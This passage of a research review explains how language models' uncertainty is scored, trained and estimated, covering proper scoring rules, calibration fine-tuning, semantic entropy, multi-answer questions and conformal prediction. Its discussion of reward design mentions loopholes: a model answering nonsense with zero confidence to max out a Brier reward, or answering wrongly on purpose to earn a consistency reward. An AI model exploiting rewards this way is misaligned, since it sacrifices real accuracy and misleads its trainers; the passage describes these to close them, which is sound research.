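The check prevented errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. But it raised every score under the stated penalty. Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22.

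But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the stakes. They would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, when the models should have attempted only questions they had more than a 75% chance of getting right. Better incentives can't make a model decline the right questions if it misjudges its chances of answering them correctly.

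The experiment also changed only the prompts and the scoring. No model was trained under the new rules, so it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from the old ones. Scores on AA-Omniscience, which already penalises errors, have improved since 2025, but they don't show this either, because the models also improved in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and declined leaves out useful hedged answers.

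*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead traces confident errors to training and grading each output separately. A penalty for wrong answers would not change that practice, and scoring a single answer cannot reveal that a model has given incompatible answers high confidence. The paper proposes also rewarding models for consistency across related questions, including between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour.

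Training for consistency addresses a real gap, but it doesn't ensure accuracy, because a model can give the same false birthday however the question is worded. Pres and colleagues would therefore keep an ordinary training objective alongside the new one, so the penalty chosen for a wrong answer would still matter.

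## Can models be trained to report their uncertainty?

A reward that counts only right answers doesn't penalize a model for claiming 95% confidence in a guess. Scoring the confidence as well could correct this, but some scoring rules would make the overconfidence worse.

### Why the Brier score favours honest reports

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and the model reports confidence q. If the answer is right, the Brier penalty is (1 − q)². If it is wrong, the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

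E(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of this curve is

−2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The penalty is therefore lowest at q = p. The same expression can also be written as

E(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the first term is the cost of misreporting and the second is uncertainty that no report can remove. For p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and about 0.36 for reporting 0.95.

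Squaring the error matters. If the penalty were the plain distance between the report and the outcome, its expected value at p = 0.6 would be

0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q

which is lowest at q = 1, so the model would do best by claiming certainty.

The trainer doesn't need to know p, the probability that an answer is right, only whether each answer was right. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) gives this as a reason to use reinforcement learning, since ordinary supervised training would need an artificial target in place of the unknown probability.

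But p can only be the probability given the information the model has. Suppose a model gets 90% of one kind of question right and 30% of another, and can't tell the two kinds apart. If they are equally common, its best report is 0.6 for both. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting 0.6, but doesn't give it the information it would need to tell the two kinds apart.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

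A reward based on the Brier score alone has a loophole. The uncertainty term p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1, but also when p is 0, so a model can get a perfect score by answering nonsense with zero confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* has the model rate an answer it has already given, which leaves less room for this trick. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

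reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model reports honestly, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward for an honest report would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

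At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a guessing game where even the best guess was usually wrong, a model trained with this reward gave an invalid answer nearly every time. The same reward didn't cause this on real questions, but rewarding the Brier score alone did, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, then tested the model on questions with both paragraphs present and on six other question sets.

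| Test questions and training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other sets, no training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Other sets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other sets, correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

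The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on maths problems gave a similar result. The expected calibration error was 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the correctness-only reward.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the added reward. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on both rewards had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

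The HotpotQA-trained model still had large calibration errors on some question sets outside its training subject. On SimpleQA, it got 12% right with an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it got 91% right with an ECE of 0.30. If nearly all the error on each set ran in one direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, which is the hard-easy effect again. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because it reported near-certainty everywhere and most of its answers there were right.

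Some of what the model learned may also be how to detect missing information in a prompt. It separated right answers from wrong ones better when some of the needed paragraphs were missing (AUROC 0.80) than when they were all present (0.69). A model can detect a missing paragraph, like the dog's missing weight in AbstentionBench, from the prompt alone.

Damani and colleagues also tried a method close to *Rewarding Doubt*, in which a model already trained for correctness learned only to improve its confidence estimates. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was 0.53, so its confidence matched its accuracy on average but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This isn't a direct test of *Rewarding Doubt*, which by their account uses a clipped logarithmic score.

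### A failed experiment and its repair

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to report its confidence, provided that some training examples express doubt. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this in a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements.

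The training failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57% to 50%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% confidence every time.

Cacioli then dropped the filter, a change he labels exploratory because it wasn't in the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the improvement. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, AUROC reached only 0.616.

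The repaired model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its 95% answers were right 77% of the time and its 5% answers 22% of the time, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones but was too extreme in both groups. Accuracy on trivia still fell to 50%.

Cacioli describes the training as compressing the model's own self-consistency, which has an AUROC of 0.999, into a single statement. That benchmark is misleading because it counts how many of the ten answers were right, which requires an answer key that no user would have. A linear probe on the original model's activations is a fairer comparison, and it reached an AUROC of up to 0.837. The trained model's reports were still less informative than the probe.

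### Training a model to say whether it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to report, yes or no, whether they know the answer to a trivia question. The model answers the question in one session and gives its report in a separate one. A "yes" earns 2 points if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while a "no" earns 1 point either way. If the reward depended only on whether the two responses matched, the model could earn it by answering wrongly on purpose and truthfully saying that it didn't know.

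The researchers used an evolution strategy instead of ordinary gradient training. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy on both questions, and moved the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored well.

To measure the result, they used a statistic from psychology,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that it claimed to know. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A model that claims to know both kinds of question equally often scores 0, no matter how often that is.

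The published figures imply that Qwen2.5-3B's hit rate rose from 23% to 71% after training, and its false alarm rate rose from 15% to 31%. Its d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The four other models trained this way started between 0.04 and 0.64 and finished between 0.89 and 0.94. Without this training, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

These are large improvements, but the best of the trained models still claimed to know the answers to almost a third of the questions it got wrong. Park and colleagues report that the gains carried over to other question sets, other languages and invented facts that they had taught the models beforehand. The invented facts are a useful check because familiarity with a subject from pretraining can't indicate whether a model knows them.

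### What does a trained model learn to detect?

Better scores can come from a general ability to recognise errors or from something narrower. To find out which, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science and other academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic, and the test topics always differed from the training topics.

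Multiple choice let the researchers read two quantities directly from the model's probabilities. The accuracy on a question is the probability given to the right option. The concentration, which they call output consistency, is

concentration = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

for M options with probabilities p₁ to p_M. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option.

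Suppose a model must choose Australia's capital from four cities. If it gives Canberra 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its accuracy is 0.97 and its concentration is about 0.88. If it gives Sydney the 0.97 instead, its accuracy drops to 0.01 but its concentration stays the same.

The researchers trained small additions to each model's weights, together with a linear probe that predicts the model's accuracy. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04, using the confidence the models stated, to 0.73, using the probe. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the change of method rather than the training.

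On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with concentration and only 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high on questions the model reliably got right, but also on many where it reliably picked the same wrong option. The predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the true accuracy was often close to zero.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result: the models' confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). The test questions were close to the training ones, since the models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication and were tested on easy multiplication. When the same models were tested on science and medicine, their confidence followed concentration instead. For models trained on science or medicine, confidence followed concentration on every test set.

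Individual questions showed the same pattern. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence tended to follow concentration rather than accuracy. Distance is not the only difference between arithmetic and the other subjects, because the size of the numbers in an arithmetic question shows how hard it is. But the way the models changed during training supports the same explanation. On science and medicine, they learned to follow concentration early, and later came to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, without a matching improvement on new topics.

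Confidence may have followed concentration because the probe was at the end of the network, beside the output probabilities from which concentration is calculated. When Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network, confidence still followed concentration on science and medicine, but most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

Training can improve a model's calibration and still leave its confident errors undetected. Suppose a model strongly favours one option on each of 100 questions from an unfamiliar topic and is right on 80 of them. If it can't tell which answers are wrong, it gets its best Brier score by reporting 0.8 confidence on all 100. It is then perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its 20 errors have the same confidence as its right answers.

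The gains that Park and colleagues found on invented facts could have the same source. A model that has learned an invented fact will probably put most of its probability on one answer, and a model that hasn't will probably spread it over several, so a report based on how concentrated the probability is would do well in both cases.

### Should models aim for faithful uncertainty instead?

In May 2026, Yona, Geva and Matias proposed a different goal in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They argue that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognising what they don't know. They conjecture that models may lack the information to completely separate truths from errors.

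If so, a model can avoid errors only by also withholding many right answers. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model gets 75% of questions right, with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, it still has to discard about 28%. This share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95.

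The best recent models may lose fewer right answers by refusing. On AA-Omniscience, only about 7% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were wrong. Assuming that answering every question wouldn't have raised its accuracy above the highest on that list, it lost at most about 13% of its right answers by refusing. This suggests that the simulation is a poor guide to how many right answers a good model must give up, though it doesn't refute a conjecture about perfect separation.

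Yona and colleagues propose that models express doubt instead of either answering flatly or refusing to answer. Under what they call faithful uncertainty, "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means it might well give a conflicting one. A model could meet this standard without being able to determine whether its answer is true. They would call an error a hallucination only if the model stated it without suitable doubt. A search agent could use the same signal to decide when to look something up.

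The results of Yax and colleagues make this goal look achievable, since concentration is the signal their models learned to report on unfamiliar topics. But the goal is weaker than most readers would expect. A model that gives the same false birthday every time would be faithful in saying "I am confident", and Yona and colleagues accept such cases as "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. A user who hears "I am confident" will probably assume the answer is likely to be right. To judge that, the user would also need to know how often the model's consistent answers are correct in that subject.

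### A limit of architecture or of training?

Much of models' failure to report their uncertainty comes from their training. Damani and colleagues cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.03 without changing the model's architecture, and the models in the other experiments also learned to give more informative reports. These results suggest that language models can learn to report their uncertainty, at least on subjects close to the training data.

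Confident errors on unfamiliar topics are harder to explain away. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal signal to distinguish them. That would be a lack of information, and any system that learned from the same text could have the same problem, whatever its architecture. Yax and colleagues also argue informally that no finite system can store a complete description of its own limits. This argument proves little about confidence scores, which need only a rough summary of those limits.

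None of these experiments compared different architectures, and all of them trained small models, so they can't rule out an architectural limit. They also don't show how much broader training would help. If models learn to estimate their accuracy mainly on familiar kinds of question, a developer could train them on a much wider range, so that fewer of users' questions would be unfamiliar.

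## What do methods that estimate uncertainty from a model's outputs measure?

Training a model to report its uncertainty requires access to its weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Many researchers therefore estimate a model's uncertainty from its outputs instead, usually by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ. The idea comes from older statistical methods that compare the predictions of several networks.

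### Comparing several networks

An ordinary neural network has one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over many possible sets and predicts by averaging over all of them. Researchers can't compute that average exactly for a network of realistic size, so they approximate it. One approximation is a deep ensemble, which consists of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation because it needs only one trained network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run, so repeated runs behave like runs of slightly different networks.

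Each method produces several probability distributions for the same question. Their spread is measured with entropy, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of the networks' own entropies + disagreement between networks

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, known as mutual information, estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between networks. If two networks both give a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If one network assigns a historical claim a probability of 1 and the other assigns it 0, the average is again 0.5 and the total is again 0.69, but all of it comes from disagreement. If a single network gave 0.5 in both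 cases, its outputs would not distinguish the randomness of the coin toss from a lack of knowledge about the claim.

Cost is the main reason these methods aren't standard for large models. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) says that most practitioners can't afford to train and run several copies of a modern language model, and that the field has largely given up trying. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of estimation methods, adds that the weights are often inaccessible. Some researchers instead vary only a small set of added weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Every copy then has the same billions of pretrained weights, so the copies will tend to share whatever false beliefs the model picked up in pretraining.

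Free text is another obstacle, because the classical methods suit a network that chooses from a fixed list of labels. Two language models that word the same answer differently would seem to disagree unless the method first compares the meanings of their answers.

A cheaper substitute is to compare models that already exist. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, have a second model read the first one's solution to a maths problem and predict each next token. At every token they compute

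H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where P and Q are the two models' predictions. This is the disagreement term for an ensemble of two. They count the tokens where it exceeds a threshold and turn the count m into a confidence of 0.95 − 0.09m, with a minimum of 0.05. Across eight models and four sets of problems, the average calibration error (ECE) was 13.0%, compared with 32.7% to 42.4% for standard scores based on the probabilities of all the tokens. The average hides a good deal of variation. For Qwen2.5-32B the error was 6.6% on one set of problems and 28.3% on a much harder one.

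### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy needs only one model. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and it has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, say ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares them in pairs. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other.
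3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose ten answers to the question about Australia's capital split into seven for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne. Then

semantic entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If all ten answers are "Sydney", there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten answers of "Canberra" also give zero. The entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on which group is right, so seven answers for Sydney and two for Canberra would also score 0.80.

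This version counts answers, so it works with any chatbot. The original version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the answers in that group, which requires access to those probabilities.

The score also depends on how the answers are grouped. "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" implies "Canberra", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a strict judge could split the seven Canberra answers into a group of four and a group of three. The entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Small samples cause the opposite error, an entropy that is too low. If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, a set of ten samples has about a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and Liang and colleagues cite work showing that the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low.

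Graph-based methods avoid the all-or-nothing grouping. They treat each answer as a point and connect every pair with a line whose weight is their similarity, from 0 to 1. One popular version puts the weights in a matrix W and computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

uncertainty = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

where I is the identity matrix, D is a diagonal matrix holding each answer's total similarity to all the answers, and the λₖ are the eigenvalues of L. If answers with the same meaning have similarity 1 and all others 0, the result is simply the number of groups. Partial similarities give values in between.

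The graph score is 3 for both the 7-2-1 split and a 4-3-3 split, but the semantic entropy is 0.80 for the first and 1.09 for the second. Two methods can therefore rank the same questions differently even when they start from the same answers and the same judgements of meaning. Ten identical wrong answers get a graph score of 1, the lowest possible.

### Are these methods only clustering?

Chen and colleagues argue that the mainstream methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty are forms of clustering, which groups items by similarity without using labels. In their view, these methods measure how consistent a model's outputs are, and researchers make a category error when they treat that consistency as a sign of whether the outputs are true.

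Clustering is a fitting description of semantic entropy and its graph-based relatives. It is less convincing for P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Chen and colleagues plot a Qwen model's internal activity during P(True) judgements and find that high and low scores form separate regions, which they take as evidence of hidden clustering. But the model computes P(True) from that activity, so we should expect some separation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism differs from grouping several answers.

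They also tested whether three methods pick out the same questions as most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B and QASC, a set of school science questions. For each pair of methods, they listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain and computed the Jaccard similarity, J, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of equal length, the share of each list that also appears on the other is 2J/(1 + J).

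| Methods compared | Jaccard similarity | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | about 15% |
| Semantic entropy and graph eigenvalues | 0.134 | about 24% |
| Graph eigenvalues and P(True) | 0.224 | about 37% |

Two random lists would have about 10% in common, so the overlap in the first pair is barely above chance. A user who sends the most uncertain tenth of answers to a human checker would send mostly different answers depending on which method they used.

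The result covers one model and one set of questions, and it doesn't show that any of the methods is bad at finding errors. If a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, two lists of 100 could contain only errors and still share no questions. The low overlap also fits poorly with the paper's main thesis. If all three methods measured the same internal consistency, their lists should share more questions.

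The results also depend on settings such as sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At temperatures near zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so semantic entropy is zero for every question and the AUROC is 0.5. Chen and colleagues respond to the defence that adjustable settings let engineers tune a method to their needs by arguing that engineers can legitimately choose the cut-off for raising an alarm, but that the underlying score shouldn't change sharply with the temperature. They are right to separate the two, because a developer who tunes the temperature on one set of questions has no assurance that it will suit another.

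### Should uncertainty measure belief or truth?

The most serious objection that Chen and colleagues discuss is that uncertainty is supposed to describe belief. If a model has learned from its training data that Australia's capital is Sydney, an accurate measure of its uncertainty should give a low value. The error would then be in the model rather than the measure.

They accept that measuring belief is useful for research, but reply that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones. They also point out that researchers already score these methods against correctness, by reporting AUROC. This is a good reply to anyone who presents semantic entropy as an error detector, but it doesn't make the measurement itself a mistake. A developer could honestly report semantic entropy as a measure of agreement, much as Yona and colleagues' "faithful uncertainty" does in words, and then test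 separately how often high-agreement answers are right.

Another objection is that agreement is a good enough proxy for truth because it achieves high AUROCs on standard tests. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) proves a result that explains when this should hold for questions with a single right answer. A model's loss on each question is defined as −ln of the probability it gives to the right answer.

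Suppose a model puts at least 99% of its probability on one answer for 60% of questions, and its average log loss over all questions is 0.5. When one of these confident answers is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss is at least −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. Confident errors can therefore make up at most 0.5/4.6 ≈ 11% of all questions, or about 18% of the confident answers. Agreement among the model's answers is a good sign that they are correct here because the model is usually right when it is confident. For subjects where the average loss is much higher, the same calculation guarantees little or nothing.

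Chen and colleagues reply that a high AUROC can hide the worst errors, and a simple case supports them. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, always with perfect agreement. Of its 300 errors, 200 vary between samples and 100 are the same every time. A random right answer beats a random wrong one two thirds of the time and ties with it otherwise, so

AUROC = 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 ≈ 0.83

A user who accepts only answers with perfect agreement will accept 800, of which 100 are wrong. This lowers the error rate from 30% to 12.5%, but no stricter threshold can lower it further. Agreement is therefore a good enough proxy when the goal is to reduce errors, but a poor one when the task can't tolerate any.

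As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose that researchers report the share of errors a method detects while raising almost no false alarms on correct answers. This measure would only partly expose the problem. In the example, the method detects 200 of the 300 errors with no false alarms, so it scores 67% even though it misses every consistent error. The error rate among answers with perfect agreement would reveal more.

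They also argue against relying on larger models to solve the problem, since post-training can make a model state its errors more consistently and persuasively. Their other recommendations include checking claims against outside sources and using conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of a single score.

### When a question has several right answers

Low agreement can also mislead, because a model's answers can differ and all be right. If a model answers "Name a season" with each of the four seasons equally often, its semantic entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, well above the 0.80 for the 7-2-1 split over Australia's capital.

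Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on how often a model gives each answer can distinguish ignorance from a question with several acceptable answers. A 7-2-1 split among three answers might perfectly match a question where all three are acceptable, or it might show ignorance about a question with one correct answer. A formula that uses only the three shares must return the same number in both cases. Ensembles have a related problem. If three models are asked to name a season and each names a different one with certainty, they disagree as much as possible even though all three are correct.

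To test this, the researchers needed questions with a known distribution of correct answers. They took 468 questions from *MAQA* (2024), a set of questions with several answers each, and 2,553 from a similar set, AmbigQA. They counted how often each answer occurs together with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, and used another model to check that the passages stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gave target probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

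They define a model's epistemic uncertainty as the distance between its answers and this target,

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σᵢ p*ᵢ ln(p*ᵢ / pᵢ)

where p* is the target distribution and p the model's. The table shows how often each method gave the higher uncertainty to the question where this distance was larger. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several (MAQA) | Several (AmbigQA) |
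|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probe trained on internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Every method did much worse when questions had several right answers, and some were no better than chance. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many methods tended to assign lower uncertainty when the model was further from the target.

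Matching the Wikipedia frequencies is an odd standard for a user, though. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% is 0.89 away from those frequencies, so it counts as seriously uninformed on this test, even though all its answers are right. The near-chance scores show that the methods can't detect a mismatch with the frequencies, not that they can't detect wrong answers.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, come closer to testing that, because they count any valid answer as correct. They also started from MAQA, and used three versions of each of 539 questions. The first version has one right answer, the second accepts any of several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third omits so much context that nobody could answer it without asking what it refers to. GPT-5 drafted the rewrites and people checked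 them. Comparing versions of the same question helps rule out differences in subject or style as explanations for the results.

The study applied 16 methods to five models, including GPT-4.1. It measured what happens when a user withholds answers, starting with the most uncertain, until 75% are gone:

score = (gain from the method − gain from random withholding) / (gain from perfect withholding − gain from random withholding)

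Random withholding scores 0 and perfect withholding scores 1. On the unclear questions, only a request for clarification counts as correct. The scores are averages over the five models.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
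| Graph eigenvalues | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods performed worse in every mixed setting, but most remained far better than random. Tomov and colleagues had also tested three of the five models, so the milder result is probably due largely to the more practical definition of an error. When a question has several right answers, agreement among a model's answers is a weaker but still useful guide to errors.

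The performance of stated confidence depended heavily on the model. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.855, compared with 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions with several right answers, GPT-4.1's score fell fairly little, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell sharply.

Unclear questions caused the reverse error. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than on ordinary questions they got wrong. Raising all the scores would reduce this error but worsen the opposite one. Users should also respond differently to the two cases, accepting varied answers to "Name a season" but clarifying a vague question.

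Methods that use more than the model's answers may do better, because the proof by Tomov and colleagues doesn't apply to them. Liang and colleagues describe one approach that generates several clarified versions of a question and has the model answer each. If the answers differ between versions but not within them, the original wording probably caused the disagreement. This approach can't help with "Name a season", because its wording is already clear.

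### What do right-or-wrong labels add?

A supervised error detector is trained on answers labeled right or wrong. Chen and colleagues exempt such detectors from their criticism because the labels connect the detector's score to something outside the model. A typical detector is a small network that takes the language model's internal activity as input, as Miao and Ungar's probes do.

Liang and colleagues measured how much the activity inside a model's network adds to agreement. They trained detectors on the same labels, each with more information than the last. The first used only the meanings of the model's main answer and 20 further samples, the second also used token probabilities, and the third added the network's internal activity.

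| Model and questions | Meanings only | Plus token probabilities | Plus internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PopQA | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PopQA | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 |

The figures are AUROCs. The gains were mostly small, and close to zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, internal activity helped most with answers the model gave with high probability. Some of the confident errors that agreement misses can therefore be detected from the model's internal activity, at least on questions like those in the training data.

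Training on labels doesn't remove the difficulty with questions that have several right answers. Tomov and colleagues trained probes to predict the same distance used in the test, but the probes' scores also fell on MAQA, to between 0.56 and 0.64.

Detectors also transfer unevenly to new subjects, as Kadavath and colleagues found when they trained a model on trivia alone to predict its own success. Calibration can fail even within one subject. Li and colleagues tested a process reward model, a network trained to judge the steps of a solution, as a baseline for their own method. Its calibration error was 6% to 10% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, where the Qwen models got 76% to 87% right. On the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where the same models got fewer than 30% right, the error was 23% to 31%. Qwen2.5-7B solved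 9% of the 2025 problems, so most of the reward model's 25% error on those solutions must come from scores that were too high. This evidence is indirect because the study wasn't designed to test transfer, but it matches the overconfidence models show on hard questions when they state their own confidence.

On unfamiliar topics, a detector may default to something close to semantic entropy, just as the confidence of the models in Yax and colleagues' study followed how concentrated their probabilities were. To catch consistent errors in tax advice, for example, a developer will probably need tax answers marked right or wrong, and will have to collect new ones when the questions or the model change.

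## Can conformal prediction guarantee a model's error rate?

Answers marked right or wrong can be used for conformal prediction as well as for training a detector. Conformal prediction takes any uncertainty score, even a crude one, and uses labelled examples to find the score cutoff that achieves an error rate chosen in advance. It usually returns a set of answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the set will contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time.

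Conformal prediction is the strongest candidate for a default protocol because it specifies, before testing, which probability the developer promises and how to achieve it. Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, list it among the topics where statistics can make language models more trustworthy. They also see a large gap between the problems these models pose and the statistical procedures designed for them. The gap is clear for free text, because the basic method needs a list of possible answers.

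### The procedure

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions and we will accept an error rate of α.

1. Collect n questions with known answers, called the calibration set.
2. For each one, compute a score that is high when the right answer looks implausible to the model, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives it.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
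4. For a new question, return every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For example, when the model gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.07 and Perth 0.03, the set is Canberra and Sydney. If it gives Canberra 0.97, the set is Canberra alone.

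The guarantee requires the 99 calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. The right answer to the new question has a score too, although we can't see it yet. Ignoring ties, that score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, so it has a 90/100 chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, it lies at or below the threshold, and the set contains the right answer. In general,

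1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit also assumes that no two scores are equal.

The argument holds for any model and any score, however poor. Nine labeled examples are enough for a 90% target, though a 99% target needs at least 99 and a 99.9% target at least 999. With fewer, the rank given by the formula is larger than the number of examples, so the system has to return every option.

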